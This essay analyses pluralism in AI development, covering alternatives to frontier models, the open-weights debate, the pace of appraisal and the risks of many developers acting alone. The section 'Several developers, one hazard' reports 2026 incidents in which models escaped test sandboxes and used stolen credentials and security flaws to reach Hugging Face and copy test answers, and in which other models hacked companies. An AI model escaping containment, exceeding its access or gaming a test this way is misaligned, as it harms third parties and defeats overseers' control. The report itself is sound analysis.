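*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) objects to the goal of building autonomous machines that match or surpass people at everything. It argues that this goal concentrates power in a small technical elite, and calls on funders to support many approaches that help people work together. Its coauthors include the economist Glen Weyl, who founded RadicalxChange, and Daron Acemoglu, whose model explains why firms neglect alternatives that people will want later.

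Their examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project, which has used software called Polis to consult the public. People vote on each other's short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that appeal to several groups. In 2015, Taiwan used this process to help decide how to regulate Uber. These examples show that technology for cooperation can work, but neither is a substitute for a frontier model that writes software or analyses data. Acemoglu has since described a closer substitute. He told Fortune (2026) that the large gains would come from AI that lets workers do things they could not do before.

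Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also wants to change what people build. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include better air filters and vaccines against pandemics, software with fewer security flaws, and tools that help people judge what is true. Many of these exist, such as Community Notes on the social network X, which attaches a correction to a post when users who usually disagree with each other find the correction helpful. Buterin's proposal would give people more uses for AI without requiring a new kind of model.

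In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre considers AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability too dangerous to build, but he would keep other development paths open. One is "Tool AI", which would have only one or two of these properties. The game-playing program AlphaGo, for example, was highly capable but could only play Go. Developers could also join several limited components into a larger system that people can monitor.

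Narrow tools of this kind are common, but Aguirre also wants guarantees that people can control the more powerful ones. Engineers would prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as an off-switch that always works. He says this is currently possible only for quite short programs and simple properties. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without more autonomous AI, and calls this "a real cost".

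In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without acting in it and would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it to check whether an action proposed by another AI was likely to cause harm. The paper sets out a research plan, not a complete system. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop one.

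In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) accept the goal of superhuman AI but would pursue it with communities of models. They argue that varied groups search more widely than individuals and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. Some models could propose risky ideas while others checked them. A community could work like a small committee, a laboratory with a manager, or science as a whole, with separate groups competing and testing one another's results.

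Developers can make the models in such a community differ in three ways. The easiest is to run copies of one model with more randomness in their answers. They can also give the copies different instructions, such as to reason like an economist or a political scientist. Training models on different data or building them with different architectures produces the deepest differences. Many current models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some parts of the network for each piece of text, but Singer and Garzino Demo say this does not count because the "experts" learn together from the same data and are likely to share the same blind spots.

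Developers already run teams of AI agents, but the agents are often copies of one model. Singer and Garzino Demo do not report building the more varied community they describe. Their argument relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that somebody in the group can improve on any inferior solution. If the best models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, a group of them may not meet that condition. Developers might have to include weaker but more unusual models and test whether the gain in variety makes up for the loss in accuracy.

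These proposals do not form a shared programme, because Aguirre wants to prevent the kind of AI that Singer and Garzino Demo hope to create. A government that agreed with all the criticisms of the current direction would still have to choose among the alternatives, or fund several with conflicting aims.

### The case for concentration

The main argument for concentrating on one path is that it has worked. General-purpose models have improved as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and one expensive training run can produce a model with thousands of uses. Splitting the budget among ten approaches might leave each with too little to produce anything useful.

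Some of the measured narrowing may be progress. Khanbayov and Kurban report that research on separate language tasks, such as correcting grammar or working out which meaning of a word a writer intended, has levelled off or declined. A general-purpose model can now do many of these tasks, so researchers have less reason to build a separate system for each. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger, in an OECD chapter on the same research, concede that concentration might be making AI research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends.

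Critics of deep learning also worried that it would serve some fields badly, and expected it to suit advertising, which has abundant data, better than education, which has less. That was reasonable when each system needed its own training data. But a model trained on a wide range of text can help a student with algebra even if the school has no data. Deep learning turned out to be more adaptable than its critics expected, which weakens the argument that different users need different technologies.

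General-purpose models have also produced results that specialised programs had not, even where engineers had spent decades improving those programs. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, gives a faster way to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. For more than two decades, many computer scientists had accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, found the core of the algorithm that refuted this hypothesis, without human input.

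The comparison is a little unfair to the specialised programs, whose makers designed them to solve particular cases, not to invent algorithms. Specialised AI has also had great successes. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold also uses deep learning, so its success is a stronger argument for building AI for varied purposes than for using varied methods.

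Pluralists can reply that success on one path is weak evidence about paths that nobody funded. Claude's result came after years of heavy investment in general-purpose models, and no one knows what the same investment in another approach would have produced. In 1985, neural networks would have compared poorly with rule-based programs. They became the leading approach because a few researchers kept working on them while most of the field preferred other approaches.

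The leading path also benefits from work on other paths. AlphaGo combined deep learning with an older method of searching through possible moves. When OpenAI's AI refuted the same hypothesis in October 2026, the software Lean checked the proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, published that month. Lean follows explicit logical rules, so it is much closer to the tradition that deep learning displaced than to deep learning itself. Without Lean, mathematicians would have to check long AI-written proofs by hand.

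This reply justifies keeping some alternatives open, but it doesn't help funders choose which to support, because any neglected idea, even a bad one, might have succeeded with enough investment. Funders need a way to judge an alternative before they have spent as much on it as on the leading approach.

Researchers can start testing a new architecture fairly cheaply by training a small version and a small transformer with the same amount of computing power, then comparing how quickly each improves with scale. State space models gained support partly through comparisons like this. The test is less reliable for an approach whose advantages appear only at large scale, and it may be unfair to one that needs a different kind of chip. In those cases a funder might have to pay for a larger trial or for new hardware.

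Comparisons of this kind cannot settle disagreements about goals. An algorithm for 3-SAT is strong evidence that general-purpose models can do original research, but it does not show whether AI should help citizens reach agreement or whether a few companies should control it.

Mateos-Garcia and Klinger suggest that governments could support other directions by giving universities more computing power, funding projects outside deep learning and tolerating more failures. Governments could also sponsor tests that reward qualities the leading approach lacks, such as low energy use. But officials would need enough expertise to choose projects well, and public budgets are much smaller than the companies'. A government that can't match the companies' spending would do better to fund alternatives the companies have little reason to try than to build a smaller version of what they already sell.

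## Does releasing model weights keep options open or close them?

A university or government that can't afford to train a frontier model can still build on one that someone else has published. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a user. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and keep it without asking the developer. Publishing weights therefore gives users more options but regulators fewer, because nobody can recall the copies.

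### What each kind of release allows

Developers can share a model in several ways without publishing everything. The last three rows of the table use the degrees of openness from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, and the first two cover more restricted ways of sharing.

| Kind of release | What the developer provides | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of a model on computers the developer controls | Give it tasks, and customise it within the developer's limits | Claude |
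| Structured access | Extra access for approved people | Test or use abilities that other customers can't | OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models for cybersecurity |
| Open weights | The weights and the code to run them | Run, modify and copy the model privately | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Open source, as the Open Source Initiative defines it | Also detailed information about the training data | Study how the developer made the model and build something similar | Pythia |
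| Fully open source | Also the training data and training code | Repeat the training and change any part of it | OLMo |

Most well-known "open" models are open only in their weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

Few developers release a model's training software and original data along with its weights, and this limits what people can change. With the weights alone, a hospital can train a model further on its own notes and run it on its own computers, so patients' data never leave the building. But a researcher who suspects that one source of training data made the model biased can't retrain the model without that source. François and Surman (2025), in *The Freedom to Create?*, argue that making something fundamentally new from a model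 requires the weights, the training software and the original data.

People may also be unable to use a model they can download. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, give the example of an open-weight model with poor documentation and little ability outside English. A closed model could do more for people in poor countries if its developer gave them free support.

### The case for release

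In July 2026, amid reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia and Microsoft led a public campaign against restrictions (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, began with 35 signatories. It had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed, although they depend on selling closed models, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

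Much of the signatories' argument is pluralist. They say that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and that customers with their own copy needn't worry about being locked in to one provider. They also see relying on a few closed models as a security risk, because one failure could affect everybody. They ask policymakers to give researchers more computing power, invest in shared data and keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions.

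Many signatories would profit from open model weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and cloud companies rent them out. Anthropic, on the other side, sells access to closed models. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show which side is right.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), explains why Mozilla signed the letter and endorses its claim that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. He also doubts that a closed developer achieves much by cutting off users who misbehave. The developer's contract lets it cut off only its own customers, and anyone else can choose from about two million open models on the website Hugging Face. This is a good objection to relying on cut-offs alone. But few of those models come close to the frontier, and a criminal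 who wants an ability that only a closed model has must first get access to that model.

Krikorian thinks the more important contest is over the software around a model, which determines what the model can access and remember. If one provider's software holds all of a company's accumulated records, the company may be unable to leave even though it could easily replace the model. He advises developers to keep a second, open model ready, which takes few resources and preserves their ability to switch. Dependence on a provider also carries political risk. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* links the growing appeal of open-weight models to tighter control of American AI by the US government and American companies. A decision in Washington can cut off a foreign hospital's access to a hosted model, but the hospital can keep running a model it has downloaded.

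Published weights may also let poorer countries start building AI instead of only buying it. Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the United Nations University, makes this case in UNU's *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us*, but adds that this will happen only if countries also invest in education, research and computing infrastructure.

Supporters of openness in AI disagree about what it is for and which policies would advance it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* reports on a workshop where participants' visions did not converge, though the organisers had expected them to. One group proposed making openness "compulsory" but also keeping systems closed where this would protect marginalised communities. Some proposals would shield open developers from legal action, while others would hold developers liable for foreseeable harm. The proposals also differed on whether to publish more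 models or help people use existing ones, and on whether openness is valuable in itself. Over half of the 75 people who registered were academics, and most participants lived in the United States, so the study can't show how common each view is.

### The case for caution

A developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban abusive users or withdraw the model if a problem appears. Users can also remove its safeguards. The letter's signatories accept much of this and write that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The British government's AI Security Institute concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a persistent risk of misuse that nobody can reverse. Publishing such a model therefore conflicts with Collingridge's advice to choose technologies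 whose mistakes are easy to correct.

Withholding weights is easier to undo than releasing them, because the developer can still publish them later. But some options disappear in the meantime. Customers may build their businesses around a hosted service, and researchers may abandon work that needs the weights, including some safety research.

Anthropic published its position three days after the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access and customers' control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that the opposite seems likely in biology, because a pathogen could spread long before anyone had produced and distributed a defence. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently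 capable models, whether open or closed.

Evidence from cybersecurity supports both answers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, replies that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as criminal gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

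A later experiment supports Papadatos's point about speed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how researchers used GLM-5.3, the next version, to study security fixes that Firefox's programmers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Software makers could deliver fixes faster in response, but hospitals and factories often can't install them immediately.

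### How far behind are open models?

Open models lag behind the best closed models, which gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no safeguards.

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this with an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and Epoch AI used its own index. For cybersecurity, AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. Barry combined cybersecurity results into a single score in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

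| Source | Date | What it measured | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | The best at each time since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 4 to 7 months |
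| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 6 to 7 months |

The best open models are therefore about three to seven months behind, depending on the test. It is less clear whether they are catching up. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, and two versions of Kimi 95 and 64 days behind in 2026. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from between six and ten months during most of 2025, but Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range. All these comparisons are with closed models that were already available to the public, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

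Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and its customers are not typical of all AI users, but the pattern matches the test results. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority so that it doesn't cede the field to China.

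### New directions or more copies?

Open weights add variety mainly in who controls a model and what people do with it. François and Surman describe the artist Jake Elwes, who retrained a facial recognition model on 1,000 images of drag queens to raise questions about gender and surveillance. A company that sold facial recognition to airports would have had little reason to retrain a model this way.

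Open weights add less variety in how people build AI. The leading open models are language models that learn in much the same way as the closed ones, and developers may have trained some of them on the closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. The security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 by distilling models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

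The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique, while Anthropic wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation. Pluralists worry instead that a distilled model gives customers another supplier but does not open another development path for AI. The model can inherit its teacher's blind spots, and its developer depends on others to keep advancing the leading path.

Free models could strengthen the leading path. A student who can download an excellent language model has less reason to try an unfamiliar design, which adds to the increasing returns that Arthur described. But a researcher with a new idea can save years by reusing parts of an existing model. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

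Mozilla's most appealing examples of new directions depend little on frontier weights. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for its own language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone. The Swiss universities that developed the Apertus model published its training data and code as well as its weights. Restricting only the most dangerous models would probably not affect any of these projects. It would do more damage to companies that want to compete with the leading developers and to safety researchers who need to examine a frontier model's internal workings.

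### Staged release, thresholds and added risk

Several policies fall between publishing every model and publishing none. One is staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few trusted people first and publishes it later. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security organisations evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use lasting restrictions, requiring organisations to register before using their strongest models for cybersecurity work.

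The value of delaying a release depends on how quickly defenders can use the time to repair weaknesses. Suppose a new model would enable ten successful attacks a month until defenders repaired the weaknesses it exploits, which would take six months from now. Publishing it immediately would lead to 60 attacks. Waiting two weeks would prevent only five of them, while waiting six months would prevent all 60. If another developer published a similar model after four months, the six-month delay would prevent 40. Users would also lose the model's benefits during the delay.

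Another approach is to set a capability threshold and let developers publish any model below it. Bateman and colleagues, who included people from several AI companies as well as their critics, agreed in 2024 that some future models might justify "precautionary friction", such as staged release, but that most would not. A threshold would protect small projects, but someone has to choose what to measure. A US executive order then in force used the computing power that went into training. This is easy to define, but distillation lets developers build capable models with much less computing power, so such a limit would miss some of the models it was meant to catch. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant, but they are harder to standardise and can miss abilities that users discover later.

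Tests must also happen before release if they are to affect it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2 and found its safeguards "mixed", but by then anyone could download the model. The American government has since set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models were exempt. For pluralists, the exemption has the advantage of sparing small developers the review, but it omits the models that the government can't later withdraw.

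Bateman and colleagues also recommend judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of tools already available. If a search engine gives the same help, publishing the model adds little danger. The benefits should be judged the same way, since a tenth similar model also adds little for users.

Whether a release passes a risk test depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than five successful attacks a year to what existing models make possible. If six developers in turn publish models that each add four, every release passes, but together they add 24 attacks a year. If the regulator instead compared each model with the tools available before the first release, it would stop the second, because the total would reach eight. But a fixed baseline can also block releases that add no risk. Once a foreign company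 has published a model that adds eight attacks a year, the regulator would block a domestic model with identical abilities, even though it might add none. A regulator could use both baselines, judging each release against current models while also tracking the total and tightening the rules if it rises too far.

No national rule can control every release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain. Anthropic favours restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would act before training instead of after release. According to Mozilla, the United States has so far declined to ban open-weight models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was asking lawmakers to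 protect access in December 2026.

Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. Researchers could measure marginal risk by giving similar groups of people a new model, an existing open model or ordinary internet tools, and comparing what each group can do in a safe test. Records of how long organisations take to install security fixes would show whether a few months' delay is useful. If most organisations take a year, a four-month lead helps them much less than it helps a company that installs fixes overnight.

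Evidence about benefits is just as important. Researchers could take a sample of projects that use open-weight models and assess how many needed a model near the frontier, and how many did something the original developer would not have done. Pluralists would lose little from delaying the release of the strongest models if most of these projects would work equally well with a two-year-old model, but much more if many depend on recent ones.

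The most useful discovery would be a safeguard that still works after a model's weights are released. Anthropic mentions early research on training models in separate modules as one promising method. If developers could release a model without its dangerous abilities, and users could not easily restore them, regulators would have much less reason to object.

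## Can pluralism work at the speed of frontier AI?

Britain's field trials of GM crops took about four years, and farmers were still waiting to plant the same crops when the results arrived. If a study of a frontier AI model took that long, nobody would still be using the model when it ended. Pluralism in AI is also difficult because developers that look independent can share the same dangers, and because having more developers makes it more likely that one of them will do something reckless.

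### Appraisal and the pace of AI

Governments and researchers usually need years to find out what people want from a technology. The mapping project on obesity ran from 2003 to 2006, and the European Union will have taken ten years to get from a court ruling on gene-edited plants to rules that apply in full.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, improved a great deal within seven months of 2026. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated how often agents completed research tasks for its staff without human help. The estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). If a citizens' panel had heard evidence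 in March and published its advice in October, that advice would have been based on agents that completed the two-to-four-hour tasks half as often as the agents in use by then.

In September, Anthropic used a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that share at 26 percent for August, up from about 1 percent five or six months earlier. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of this work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure matters less than how fast it rose.

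Expert reviewers work faster than public panels, but they also struggle to keep up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If the central figure is right, Anthropic made as much progress during the 11-week review as it would previously have made in about 22 weeks.

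In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that models from 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, almost four months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so the delay might grow.

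The public sees less of the evidence than METR does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the information could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, but it means competition between developers, which pluralists might otherwise welcome, can make public appraisal harder.

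The best pluralist reply is that much of an appraisal stays valid when a new model comes out. Multicriteria mapping, for example, records people's priorities as well as their scores. A nurse may decide that hospitals should use AI agents only if staff can overrule them, and this condition applies equally to next year's agents. A government could therefore hold the slow discussions about priorities in advance and ask engineers to update the scores every month. But this would not help when a new model can do something nobody had considered. The engineers would also need the evidence that companies now redact.

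### How an early lead could grow

An AI system that can do AI research has an advantage beyond the increasing returns in Arthur's model, because its developer can use it to build a better successor, which then speeds up the next round of research. Rivals don't get this help until the developer releases the system, and developers often use their strongest systems internally first.

Such a lead grows in ability, but not necessarily in time. Suppose two developers follow the same course, one three months behind the other, and models gain 10 points on some test every three months. The second developer trails by 10 points. If help from AI doubles the pace for both, the second developer is still three months behind but now trails by 20 points. The time gap widens only if the leader has something the follower lacks when it reaches the same stage, such as more money for chips. It shrinks if the follower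 can copy the leader's methods. The best open-weight models have stayed roughly three to seven months behind closed ones, so there is no clear sign yet that the time gap is widening, although companies' private models may be further ahead.

Approaches that differ from the leading one are at greater risk of falling behind when AI speeds up research. Suppose an alternative to today's language models needs five years of research before anyone could use it. Suppose also that AI agents double the speed of research on language models but speed up work on the alternative by only 20 percent, because they have seen little code or writing about it. The alternative would be ready in a little over four years, but by then language models would have made more than eight years' progress at the old pace, instead of the five they would have made without AI's help. Nobody seems to have measured this difference,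 but agents probably help more with familiar methods than with unfamiliar ones.

Several things limit how much AI agents accelerate research. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI calculated that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. It does not expect progress to rise as fast as such figures, because people still set the priorities and experiments need scarce computing power. If agents make half the steps in a project ten times faster and the other half take as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. OpenAI also found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

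The same agents could also make neglected approaches cheaper to explore. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. For $6 million, a research council could give ten outside researchers that much AI for 250 working days, though they would also need computing power for training. This would narrow the gap only if companies sold outsiders access to models as good as the ones their own staff use. The outsiders might also have to accept that the company selling them access could see their work, even if they hoped to replace its approach.

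### Several developers, one hazard

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, reached the internet and got into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws to copy the test's solutions from a database. OpenAI said the models were trying to do well on the test.

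Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had entered outside systems during tests, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes such behaviour as an industry-wide risk.

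Customers could choose among these four companies but had no obvious way to avoid the hazard, because all four were building general-purpose models that could act on a computer and were testing how well those models could break into systems. The branching argument assumes that a hazard is confined to the path a government restrains, but here a regulator that stopped one company's tests would have left the same danger at the other three.

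The incidents do not prove that the models share a flaw, because poorly isolated tests could lead to similar break-ins by very different models at different companies. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. Better isolation would prevent the accidental connection but would not stop models from discounting such evidence, which they might also do at work.

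Developing fundamentally different kinds of AI could help, but only if customers or regulators actually move away from the hazardous systems. Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would not act in the world, so it could not break into a database to get a better score. But adding it would not make existing agents less dangerous. One failure by a dangerous agent may be enough to harm people, however many safe alternatives exist, whereas one successful vaccine was enough to protect people, whatever happened to the other candidates.

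### Ten developers or one controller

Suppose each of ten developers has a 5 percent chance of taking some dangerous step, and they decide independently. The chance that none of them takes it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. To bring that 40 percent down to 5 percent, each developer would have to reduce its own chance to about 0.5 percent.

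Good intentions don't solve the problem, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explained in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. All the scientists want to do good, but the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing. So the group will act too often, even if its members are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average.

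The same can happen with the release of an AI model. Suppose a release would do 10 units more harm than good, and each developer's estimate is right on average, but the errors have a standard deviation of 6 units. Any one developer then has about a 5 percent chance of mistakenly thinking the release would do more good than harm, and the chance that at least one of ten developers makes this mistake is again about 40 percent. Auctions have a similar effect, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item is worth.

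Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People who could act alone can discuss the decision first, take into account that nobody else has chosen to act, or defer to the group or to someone it trusts. Even a weak form of deference, in which a developer needs just one of the other nine to agree, would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 40 percent to 9 percent.

Pluralists usually value independent judgement, but here it is part of the problem. If all ten developers relied on the same assessment, there would be a 5 percent chance that all of them took the dangerous step and a 95 percent chance that none did. Disagreement makes it more likely that someone in a group will see a good idea that most people would miss, but also that someone will support a bad one.

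The obvious alternative is to put one organisation in charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the American government to take over the development of the most powerful AI in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. If a single controller were only as careful as each of the ten developers, the chance that anyone takes the dangerous step would fall from 40 percent to 5 percent. But the controller could mistakenly reject something valuable that nobody else would be free to try, or use its power for its own benefit.

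Whether ten developers are safer than one depends heavily on how far the harm from a mistake spreads. If a mistake harms only the developer's own customers, and each of the ten has a tenth of the market, the average harm is the same as with one developer. But the ten will rarely all fail at once, and customers can leave a developer that fails. If a single mistake could harm everyone, for instance by helping someone to start a pandemic, ten developers are much more dangerous than one. Pluralists can accept this and still want variety almost everywhere, provided that developers make a few especially dangerous decisions jointly or under a common rule. The main difficulty is identifying those decisions in advance.

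### Building the state's capacity to act later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but prepare to regulate it well. The proposal starts from four assumptions. Within ten years, AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what AI that powerful would be able to do or how best to govern it. Governments would eventually have to oversee it because it would have important military uses. And governments need years to build the capacity for this, so they can't wait until such AI exists.

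Most of their measures would give officials better information or more expertise:

- Developers would report sensitive details about safety and security to the government and publish the rest, and independent auditors would check that they followed their own policies.
- Employees could warn the government about serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken a law.
- Governments would test frontier models themselves, pay for more independent testing, and recruit more AI specialists, including a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.
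- Governments would help companies protect model weights from theft by foreign states.
- Agencies would be able to update the definitions in AI rules, and some rules would take effect only when a specified event occurred.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrates the case for legal definitions that agencies can update. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold.

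Radical optionality is option value in its simplest form, with the government holding the option. The government keeps its choice of future laws open while companies develop AI as they like. This does nothing directly to keep different kinds of AI in development. A citizen who wants AI that helps workers instead of replacing them would gain a better-informed government, but might find after ten years that no such AI was ready to use.

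Winter and Bullock therefore address only half of Collingridge's dilemma. Their measures would help officials learn about AI's dangers sooner, but even officials who understood the dangers could find that hospitals, banks and armies had come to depend on the technology. Winter and Bullock emphasise that regulations are hard to change once governments have adopted them. Technologies are also hard to change once institutions depend on them, which gives governments a reason to fund alternatives as well as inspectors.

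They also argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify the cost when so much is at stake. But almost any proposal might have a 5 percent chance of doing some good, including proposals that conflict with one another. Skilled inspectors are also scarce, even with ample money, so governments still have to decide which measures would help most. The same argument would also justify spending enormous sums on alternative kinds of AI, which Winter and Bullock do not propose.

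Preparation can fail because officials don't notice a danger in time, or because they notice it but disagree about what it means. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, admits that he can't promise everyone will agree on when regulation has become necessary. A rule that takes effect automatically at a threshold would help, but METR and Anthropic found it hard to say whether the July models had crossed a threshold, even with the company's private data.

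A government could also abuse its new powers. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers off their list for this reason. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Reporting rules and better-paid inspectors are harder to abuse than a power to seize or shut down a model, but they are also less useful in an emergency.

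### Making society harder to harm

Another response relies less on controlling developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan stand between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They expect AI to be transformative and keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They call for institutional reform and regard societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

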